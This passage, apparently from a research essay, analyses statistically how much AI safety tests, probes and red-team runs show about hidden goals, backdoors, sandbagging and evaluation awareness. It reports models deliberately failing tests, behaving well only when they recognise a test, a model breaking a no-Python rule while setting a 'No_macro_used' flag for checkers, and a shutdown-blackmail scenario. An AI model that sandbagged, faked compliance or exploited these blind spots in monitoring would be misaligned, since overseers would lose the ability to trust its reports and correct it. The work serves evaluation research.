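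Success on a test can show that a model has an ability, because a model can't solve fifty hard problems by luck. It doesn't show that the model was concealing the ability when it failed earlier, since a confusing prompt or a lack of tools may have caused that failure. A password that switches the ability on is much better evidence of concealment than a cleverer prompt that improves the score.

How much a failed attempt to elicit an ability shows depends on the method and the task. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, discusses experiments in which Hofstätter and colleagues tried to recover deliberately suppressed abilities from models. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from a model that had undergone circuit-breaking, training that disrupts the internal activity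 behind unwanted outputs. A tester who had tried only prompts on that task could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do it. Fine-tuning can also mislead a tester, by teaching the model an ability it didn't have. This is less likely when a few examples are enough, as they often were in experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues on models that needed a password to show their abilities.

As with the strict test, a confession is much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose 5% of models with a hidden goal confess when asked, and 0.1% of models without one make a false confession. A confession then multiplies the odds that a model has a hidden goal by 50, and a denial multiplies them by 0.95. If developers have trained a model not to confess, its denials are even weaker evidence. Mahran makes a related point about abilities. If a model falsely claims that it can tell two inputs apart,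 a tester can disprove the claim by giving it both. But a model that falsely claims it can't tell them apart can behave exactly as if this were true, and then no behavioural test will refute the claim.

The absence of a flag from a probe can be strong evidence in one situation and no evidence in another. For FAR.AI's probe on the Bird Labs model, the absence of a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 0.06 (0.06/0.98) when the model was denying its goal to enterprise customers. With free-tier customers the ratio was 1, so a missing flag was no evidence of whether the model had the goal.

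### Tests of prerequisites

Some tests check for an ability that a hidden property would require, rather than for the property itself. Google DeepMind used this approach in a safety case for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing objectives that conflict with the developers' intentions.

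DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. It then uses evaluations on simplified tasks to argue that Gemini lacks sufficient stealth or sufficient awareness. If such harm requires both abilities, lacking either is enough to rule it out.

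These evaluations are hoop tests for scheming. Suppose 30% of models have both abilities and a tenth of those are inclined to scheme, so that 3% of all models are capable schemers. With a perfect test of the abilities, the probability that a model is a capable schemer would fall to zero if it failed but rise only to 10% if it passed. A harder or more realistic test wouldn't raise it further, because a capable model passes whether or not it is inclined to scheme. Failing doesn't show that a model has good intentions either, because it may have bad ones and lack the ability to act on them.

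*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument using methods from safety engineering. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond clarifying the main claim and offering it a chance to comment on a draft. They note that developers are trying to improve situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth, because these also make a model more useful. A model can therefore pass the tests simply because its developers made it more useful, and a failure by Gemini 2.5 Pro is little evidence of how its successors will do.

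The reviewers dispute the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents and involved no stealth. They show that ordinary controls can let a very damaging change through, but a deliberate saboteur would also need to find such a change and get it accepted. Still, if one unnoticed change can be enough, a model that fails the stealth tests might cause severe harm with less stealth than DeepMind's argument requires.

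They then ask whether each set of results is more likely if the claim it supports is true than if it is false. They don't publish numerical likelihood ratios because these would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. They judge that the stealth results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show this level of stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the broader claim that it lacks such stealth where it matters in deployment. They reach the same two verdicts on situational awareness. This seems reasonable because a deployed model may have tools and accumulated context that the tests don't provide.

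Their objection about sandbagging is more serious. DeepMind offers no proof that Gemini was not deliberately underperforming, and a model with stealth and situational awareness could recognise the test and fail it on purpose. Suppose that 95% of models with these abilities pass when they try, and 95% of models without them fail. A failure then multiplies the odds that a model has the abilities by 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. If 30% of models with the abilities would deliberately fail, the chance that such a model fails rises to 33.5% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05), and the ratio rises to about 0.35. If all of them would deliberately fail, the ratio is slightly above 1, and failing is no longer evidence of inability. A tester worried about schemers should use the rate of deliberate failure among models inclined to scheme, which is probably higher than the rate among capable models in general.

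The DeepMind researchers list several defeaters, considerations that would undermine their argument if true. According to Barrett and colleagues, the researchers accept that these are important but maintain that the safety case will hold in the near future. The reviewers object that the researchers neither estimate the remaining risks nor explain why those risks are acceptable. A defender could add that a model with weak situational awareness would find it difficult to fail convincingly. This argument has some force for early models, especially if their predecessors also failed and their scores are rising gradually. But it relies on other evidence that the model is weak, since the failed test alone can't show that the model was trying.

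### When absence could be proved

No analysis can separate two models that give identical observations. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, apply this standard statistical argument to decisions about whether to deploy an updated AI agent. They consider a safe situation and a harmful one that produce exactly the same records before deployment. A decision rule that uses only the record, perhaps with some random numbers, returns "deploy", "hold" or no decision with the same probabilities, p, q and r, in both situations.

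Suppose that in both situations the rule deploys with probability p, holds with probability q and gives no decision with probability r. Its chance of a wrong decision is p in the harmful situation, where deploying is wrong, and q in the safe situation, where holding is wrong. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of p and q is at least (1 − r)/2. If the rule gives no decision 20% of the time, it will be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the situations.

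A tester's overall error rate can still be below 40%. If only 1% of such updates are harmful, a tester who always deploys is wrong in 1% of cases, though these include every harmful update. The records have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they don't change the tester's estimate of the probability that an update is harmful. The argument requires the records to have exactly the same distribution in both situations. If the distributions differ even slightly, some records are more likely in one situation than the other, and enough independent records would let a tester tell the two apart.

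Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated updates in which the safe and harmful versions share every record. Each of nine decision rules gave the same answer for both versions of every pair. The pairs were designed to produce this result, so it checks that the software works but doesn't show how often real audits face the problem. A more informative experiment added data on harm after deployment. With 20,000 observations, their monitor correctly separated the safe and harmful versions of all 272 updates. In a separate set of 18 conditions, many of them harder, it met their standard for reliability in only four. New observations could reveal a difference that more analysis of the old records couldn't, but 20,000 weren't always enough.

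Mahran applies similar reasoning to concealed abilities. In his example, a judge sends solutions to a model and asks for replies that the judge can't distinguish from the originals. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final digit from 0 to 9, but the judge reads only the digit. One model can recognise flawed reasoning, while a weaker one also reads only the digit. If both always reply with valid reasoning and the matching digit, both pass every time. If the judge also read the reasoning, the stronger model could prove its ability by answering flawed solutions with flawed reasoning. But if it kept giving the same replies, it would fail on every flawed solution, just as the weaker model would.

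More generally, Mahran proves that a model which draws at least as many distinctions as a weaker one could reproduce the weaker one's behaviour exactly, in which case no behavioural test could separate them. The theorem assumes that a model's reply depends only on the current input, including any random numbers used to choose the reply, and not on earlier tests. It proves that a suitable way of responding exists, but does not guarantee that the model knows how the weaker one behaves or can compute the same replies, and the model would need both to imitate it. The theorem also does not cover fine-tuning a model or adding noise to its weights, because this produces a different model, which may reveal what the original was hiding.

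Mahran concludes that a safety case relying only on behaviour must assume the model's cooperation. This is right for a case that claims to prove an inability, but a developer may only need to show that the ability is improbable. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and that 2% of models with the ability would conceal it perfectly while the rest would eventually reveal it. If the model fails a thorough series of tests, the probability that it has the ability falls to about 2%. Further behavioural tests can't lower it any more, because a perfect concealer would fail them all. Nobody has a good estimate of the real proportion of perfect concealers.

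Models that behave identically can have different activations, which is why a probe could separate FAR.AI's concealing and honest models when their denials could not. But a probe also discards information. The toy probe from earlier gave the activations (2, −1) a score of 1.5, and it would give (1, 2) the same score, since 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 1.5. If a model's activations were (2, −1) when it was pursuing a hidden goal and (1, 2) when it wasn't, this probe could not detect the difference. A linear probe on a layer with 4,000 activations reduces them to one number, so the activations can change in 3,999 independent directions without affecting the score.

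Mahran's result for probes follows from this. If a probe gives two inputs different scores, the model must represent them differently, but it may also do so when the scores are equal, unless the probe loses no information from the activations it reads. For a tester looking for one property, a less strict condition is enough: activations with the property must never produce the same score as activations without it. The probe would also have to cover every place where the model could carry the information, since a goal missing from one layer or token may be present at another.

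A negative probe result would prove that a model lacks the property only if the result's likelihood ratio were exactly zero, which requires a sensitivity of 100% for every model that could have the property. Researchers can't establish this by testing the probe on more model organisms, because the next model might represent the property differently. They would need to understand how models represent the property well enough to show that the probe couldn't miss it.

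## How much a run of clean behavioural tests shows

Testers seldom stop at one prompt. They try hundreds or thousands, and if the model behaves well every time, they have a clean result. How much it shows depends on two rates. Let q1 be the probability that a single trial brings out the behaviour in a model with the hidden property, and q0 the probability that it does so in a model without it. A trial is then clean with probability 1 − q1 if the model has the property and 1 − q0 if it doesn't. If the trials are independent, these probabilities multiply:

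ratio for n clean trials = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Suppose a backdoor fires on 1 prompt in 1,000 and a benign model never produces the same behaviour, so that q1 = 0.001 and q0 = 0. One clean prompt has a likelihood ratio of 0.999. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has a ratio of 0.999^520, or 0.594. For a tester who initially gave the backdoor a 10% probability, the run lowers the odds from 1 to 9 to 0.594 to 9, a probability of about 6%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 2,400 clean prompts in total.

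The next table starts from the same 10% suspicion and shows how much of it remains after longer runs and for rarer backdoors.

| How often the backdoor fires | After 520 clean prompts | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 100 | 0.06% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 3.9% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.95% | 9.1% | 3.9% |

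A clean run of tests is informative once it is long enough that a backdoor would probably have fired. If the run is long enough for the backdoor to fire once on average, a backdoored model still passes 37% of the time.

These figures assume that the test prompts can contain the trigger. If they can't, q1 is zero and the ratio stays at 1 however many prompts the tester tries. Usually the tester doesn't know which case applies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a backdoored model's trigger is something the test prompts can't contain. A backdoored model then has at least a 30% chance of passing a run of any length, so the ratio can't fall below 0.3, and an initial 10% probability that the model is backdoored can't fall below about 3%.

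### An upper bound on a rate

Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. They can still work out how common the side effect might be, by finding the rate p at which a run of n clean cases would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). After 520 clean prompts, the upper limit is about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than 5% of such runs would be clean. That doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is lower, because that probability also depends on how plausible the tester found each rate beforehand.

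An upper bound on a model's failure rate doesn't show that the model lacks a hidden property. The backdoor that fires on 1 prompt in 1,000 is well below the limit of 1 in 174, so the bound is correct for both the backdoored model and the benign one and doesn't help tell them apart. A bound may be enough for a developer if each failure does little damage. But a rate of 0.57% would mean 5,700 failures in a million conversations, and a model with a hidden goal might need only one good opportunity to act on it.

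The bound also assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three uses only the number of patients or prompts. If an automated grader detects half of all failures, the bound after 520 clean prompts doubles to about 1.15%.

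### When a clean run outweighs a failure

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that whether a tester learns more from one failure than from any number of successes depends on how common the failure would be. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and a reader can check it with a calculator.

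Kaur compares two hypotheses that both allow failures, one with a failure rate of p and the other with half that rate. This comparison applies when a developer claims that a new version has halved the number of harmful replies. If p is 0.1%, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is 0.375 bits in favour of the lower rate. A run of the same length with exactly one failure has a ratio of 1.54, or 0.625 bits in favour of the higher rate, so it is stronger evidence than the clean run, but both are weak.

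As p rises, a clean run becomes less likely under the higher rate. For small p, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about −np/2 for a clean run and ln 2 − np/2 for one failure. These are equal in size when p = (ln 2)/n, which for 520 prompts is 1.33 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 750. Above this rate, a clean run is stronger evidence than one failure.

Kaur correctly calculates that, at p = 1%, a clean run carries 3.8 bits and a single failure 2.8, so the clean run has 1.4 times the weight. At this rate, both results favour the safer hypothesis. It predicts between two and three failures in 520 prompts and the other predicts about five, so a single failure is closer to what the safer hypothesis predicts. Kaur notes that a single failure counts against the model only when p is below twice the crossing rate, or about 1 in 375. A clean run therefore outweighs such a failure only when p is between about 1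 in 750 and 1 in 375.

The choice of hypotheses matters even more. A tester looking for a backdoor usually wants to compare a backdoored model with one that never or hardly ever shows the behaviour. The table below keeps p at 0.1% and the run at 520 prompts, and changes only the failure rate under the safer hypothesis.

| Failure rate under the safer hypothesis | Ratio for a clean run | Ratio for exactly one failure |
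|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0.59 | no upper limit |

A clean run is weak evidence in every row, but a failure ranges from weak evidence to proof. Kaur warns against comparing the ratio for a clean run under one pair of hypotheses with the ratio for a failure under another. In one example, this mistake makes the failure look 18 times as strong as the clean run, when the correct figure is 1.7.

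### Attack success rates and positive controls

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. If they measure it on models that have the property, it estimates q1, but they also need q0, the same rate for models without the property.

Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a red-team campaign brings out harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which is 3.17 bits in favour of safety. With a fixed set of prompts, and rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for safe ones, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the campaign also succeeds against 90% of safe models, the likelihood ratio when it fails is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the failure provides no evidence. If it succeeds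 against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns give a total of 2.92 bits, less than a single failure in the first example.

An attack can succeed against a safe model because the prompt nearly forces a harmful reply, or because an automated judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. One study may count a single reply to each request, while another counts the most harmful of many. A tester who measured q1 with fifty attempts per request and q0 with one would overestimate how well the test separates the two kinds of model.

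To estimate q1, the tester needs positive controls, which are models known to have the property. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests detect the property in them. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how much a clean result should lower the probability that a model has the property.

Testing only a few controls leaves q1 very uncertain. If a campaign succeeds on 9 out of 10 model organisms, the 95% confidence interval for q1 runs from about 55% to 99.7%. With q0 at 10%, the ratio for a failed campaign could be anywhere from about 0.003, which would nearly rule out the property, to 0.49, which would only halve the odds that the model has it. The property may also be easier to detect in the controls than in the suspect model, particularly if that model recognises tests and behaves well during them.

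Kaur considers q0 harder to estimate, because estimating it requires models that really are acceptable. However, small errors in q0 make little difference to how much a clean result shows. If q1 is 90%, lowering q0 from 10% to zero changes the ratio only from 0.11 to 0.10. A tester who can only say that q0 is below some limit can use the limit itself, which understates the evidence.

### Counting independent trials

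The formula for a clean run uses the number of independent trials, which testers can easily overcount. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because an independent repetition would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed.

Fixed sets of prompts have a similar problem because their makers often write many prompts from one template. Survey statisticians correct for this using the design effect:

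design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. For the backdoor that fires on 1 prompt in 1,000, the ratio rises from 0.594 to about 0.86, which makes the clean run weaker evidence. Kaur notes that using the effective sample size in the formula is an approximation. The loss is much larger if the trigger is part of a template's fixed wording, because then either all 25 prompts contain it or none do, and the tester has in effect run about 21 trials.

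Several replies to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur uses the example of Claude 2, for which Anthropic reported that 4 out of 328 test prompts produced a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience.

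Sampling more replies can reveal failures that a single reply would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most probable token at every step, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will always refuse the same request.

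The researchers used an automated judge, and its mistakes would also accumulate over so many replies. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, spread evenly over the requests, about 63% of requests that received only harmless replies would still have at least one flag. Its error rate was probably lower, because it flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

### Test prompts and real use

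Even a long run of independent trials covers only the kinds of prompt the testers used. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The real messages came mainly from ordinary users, so the test prompts may be more like genuine attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of genuine attacks.

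Kaur points out that a clean run sets no limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption linking the test prompts to the deployment prompts. For example, if no prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times the rate in the test, so 520 clean prompts would limit it to about 5.7%. A trigger that occurs in deployment but never in the test breaks this assumption.

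#### Sampling from real use

One reply to the objection is to take the test prompts from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers cut off a recent conversation after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. A model is also less likely to recognise such a test, because the user's messages are real.

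In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

Its forecasts of actual rates were less impressive, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

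After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI searched about 700,000 of the model's replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. It inferred that no new kind occurs in more than about 1 reply in 35,000. This limit is almost seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because OpenAI assumed that the search would reliably notice only behaviours that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds.

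The inference depends on the search finding every new kind of behaviour that occurs that often. The researchers' only positive control is calculator hacking, which their method would have found in an earlier model before its release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. If the search can't detect a form of deception, checking more replies won't reveal it.

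Still, the sample shows that more trials can extend Kaur's limit on what testing can achieve. Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 trials. A clean run of that length can't even halve the odds of the higher failure rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. With 700,000 independent trials, that threshold falls to about 2 in a million. Even then, a clean run is weak evidence against rarer failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure that occurs in one conversation out of 10 million would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

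Past conversations may also lack the trigger, just as prompts set in 2023 lacked the sleeper agent's.

Agents that use software tools are harder to test in this way, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the testers want to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using copies of the relevant code and records of earlier responses. A third model was shown pairs of real and simulated runs and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the code and records, that rate fell to 11.6%.

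Outside testers usually can't get private conversations, so the OpenAI researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. OpenAI notes that the conversations people volunteer may not represent more sensitive uses, which could be where a hidden property matters most.

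#### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers can also estimate the rate of rare failures from behaviour they can measure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each test prompt and study how it rises among the riskiest prompts. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts each have at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 0.1% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, a fall of a quarter. The method assumes that this value falls by another quarter each time the prompts become ten times rarer, to 5.2 and then 3.9. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then have about a 2% chance of producing a harmful reply.

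When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, so their method helps when a test has too few prompts but not when its prompts are unrealistic. They also assume that risk rises smoothly from one prompt to the next. A backdoor may break this assumption, since the probability of the behaviour can be almost zero for every prompt without the trigger and almost 100% for a prompt with it.

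Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a rare reply to a particular prompt. They change a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if 50 of 500 replies are harmful and each of those 50 has a weight of 0.001, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

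Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of answering harmfully when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The most effective of 25 rewordings raised this to 28%. Even a precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the chance for a very similar one.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model writes extremely long replies, a tester could find the prompts that produce the longest tenth of replies, generate variations of them, keep the longest tenth again, and repeat. Three such steps reach events with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals.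 However, they used artificially constructed prompts and caution that the results don't estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment. The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, as reply length does. A backdoor that either fires or doesn't provides no intermediate steps to follow.

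## When the model can tell that it is being tested

All these methods assume that a model with the hidden property behaves the same way in a test as it would anywhere else. This may not be true of a model with evaluation awareness, meaning one that recognises when it is being tested. Such a model could hide the property by behaving well until the test is over.

Let a be the probability that a model with the property recognises the whole series of tests and behaves well throughout because of it. Otherwise, each of n independent trials brings out the behaviour with probability q1, as before. The probability of a clean run is then:

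P(clean run | property) = a + (1 − a)(1 − q1)^n

If models without the property always pass, this is also the likelihood ratio for a clean run. More tests shrink the second term towards zero but don't change a. With a = 0.3, the ratio never falls below 0.3, so passing any number of tests lowers the odds that the model has the property by at most a factor of about 3.3. A trigger that the test prompts can't contain has the same effect.

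The table below starts from a 10% suspicion and a behaviour that appears on 1 prompt in 1,000.

| Chance of recognising the whole series (a) | Suspicion left after 520 clean prompts | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 0.55% |
| 30% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 9.6% | 9.1% |

Test recognition has little effect on the result of the short run of prompts, because that run was weak evidence to begin with. It almost entirely determines the result of the longer run. After 10,000 clean prompts, a tester who thinks a is 30% would learn more from making the tests harder to recognise than from running a million more prompts of the same kind.

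A long run of tests without a failure can be evidence that a model has the hidden property. Suppose benign models fail by accident on 0.05% of prompts. Models with the property have a 30% chance (a = 0.3) of recognising the tests and avoiding every failure, and otherwise fail on 1% of prompts. After 400 prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio of the hidden property to the benign explanation is about 0.38, which favours the benign explanation. The ratio is back to about 1 after 2,400 prompts and reaches 3.7 after 5,000, because a benign model has only an 8% chance of getting through 5,000 prompts without an accident, compared with 30% for a model with the property. This reversal disappears if benign models also become more careful when they recognise a test.

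### Recognition that varies from prompt to prompt

Models usually carry no memory from one test to the next, so a model can recognise a whole series of tests only if they share some feature, such as a writing style or a simulated computer with implausibly few files. Alternatively, a model might misbehave only when it finds good evidence that a situation is real. It would then pass every test that lacks such evidence.

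If the model instead recognises each prompt independently, with probability r, more tests help. The behaviour then appears at a rate of (1 − r) × q1, and the likelihood ratio for a clean run is [1 − (1 − r) × q1]^n. If the model recognises 30% of prompts, the tester needs about 1.4 times as many for the same evidence, and if it recognises 90%, ten times as many. With r at 90%, 100,000 clean prompts would nearly rule out the behaviour in the table, but with a at 90% they would leave the suspicion at 9.1%.

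However, r has to be the recognition rate among the prompts that would otherwise bring out the behaviour, which may differ greatly from the average across all prompts. If 1% of prompts give a model a real chance to act on its goal and it recognises exactly those as tests, its average recognition rate is only 1%, but it will pass every time. This is plausible, because a scenario that gives a model both a motive and an easy opportunity for blackmail is probably less lifelike than a request to fix a spreadsheet.

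### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without saying so, and it can recognise a test and say so without changing its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour directly biases a clean result. In its constitution for Claude, a document describing how its models should behave, Anthropic asks for consistent behaviour whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A model that achieved this perfectly could recognise every test without directly biasing the results.

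Statements are the easiest of the three to count. A second language model reads the model's written reasoning and flags any remark that this may be a test. But a model can make fewer such remarks even as it recognises more tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures on this from the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

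Asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested may prompt a suspicion it didn't have while it was working, or the model may answer dishonestly. The 45.5% figure is a sensitivity, so a tester would also want the false-positive rate on real conversations.

#### Editing the reasoning

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* summarises a 2025 study of scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The reasoning models in the study, which included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, often wrote that they suspected a test. To find out whether this stated awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. The models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed the awareness and less often when they added it. Safety training had also made such remarks more common, so some of its apparent benefit could have come from models becoming more alert to tests,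 in which case that part would disappear in real use.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. But a model may still recognise a test after the sentence saying so is deleted, so the experiment may understate the total effect of recognition. The effect also seems to depend on the model and the behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues report that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff made similar edits to open-weight reasoning models in 2026 and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem instead altered models' internal activations and found effects that differed between models, even in direction, so testers can't apply one model's correction factor to another.

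Test results may also be misleading when a model's reasoning doesn't mention being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and others in which training taught models how evaluations are designed. This training may have led the models to score as safer even when they never mentioned a test.

#### Reading unspoken recognition

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an attempt to detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't say so. One network turns an activation vector into a passage of English, and another turns the passage back into a vector. Anthropic trains the two together to make the rebuilt vector match the original. For this to work, the passage has to carry the information in the activation, but the training doesn't directly require it to be a true description.

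Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method on a scenario in which the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons and did not mention a test. The autoencoder's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder reports that descriptions like this made up more than 5% of the total in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model almost never said it was being tested.

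How much recognition a 5% reading implies depends on the method's own error rates. If the model recognises a share R of the tests, and the method has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, then:

share flagged = R × s + (1 − R) × f

Rearranging gives R = (share flagged − f)/(s − f), where R is the share of tests the model recognised, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. If we assume for illustration that s is 50% and f is 1%, a flagged share of 5% implies that the model recognised about 8% of the tests. If f is instead 5%, the same flagged share implies that it recognised none. The passages are right about general topics around 64% of the time, but about specific details, such as quotations and numbers, only 24% of the time. Mentioning an evaluation at all is closer to a general topic, so the 24% figure probably understates their accuracy for this use.

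The readings also don't show that Opus 4.6 would have resorted to blackmail if it had thought the situation was real. A case from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, comes closer to linking a model's awareness of being checked with its behaviour. The model was told not to use macros or Python scripts, but it used Python anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True in its code. Its written reasoning didn't mention anyone checking, but the autoencoder's passages described the variable as a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers". The code supports this reading, since it is hard to see what else the variable was for.

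For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic tried to measure how often recognising a test affected the model's choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal state treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports these figures and objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

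The objection is right and matters for the arithmetic. A choice shaped by awareness of the test could be a refusal that the model would not otherwise have made, which would raise *a*, or only a remark that the files look artificial. The score is also a judge's interpretation of one transcript. Measuring an effect would require comparing the model's behaviour in the same situation with and without that awareness.

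These percentages describe how often particular models recognise tests, and it is mostly unknown whether those models have a hidden property. None of the percentages is therefore an estimate of a. A model trained or motivated to conceal something could well look harder for signs of a test.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

The simplest comparison is between prompts that tell the model it is being tested and prompts that don't. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of this kind, which took a couple of days, on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. The model was given a honeypot, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. One version of the prompt opened with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

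| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

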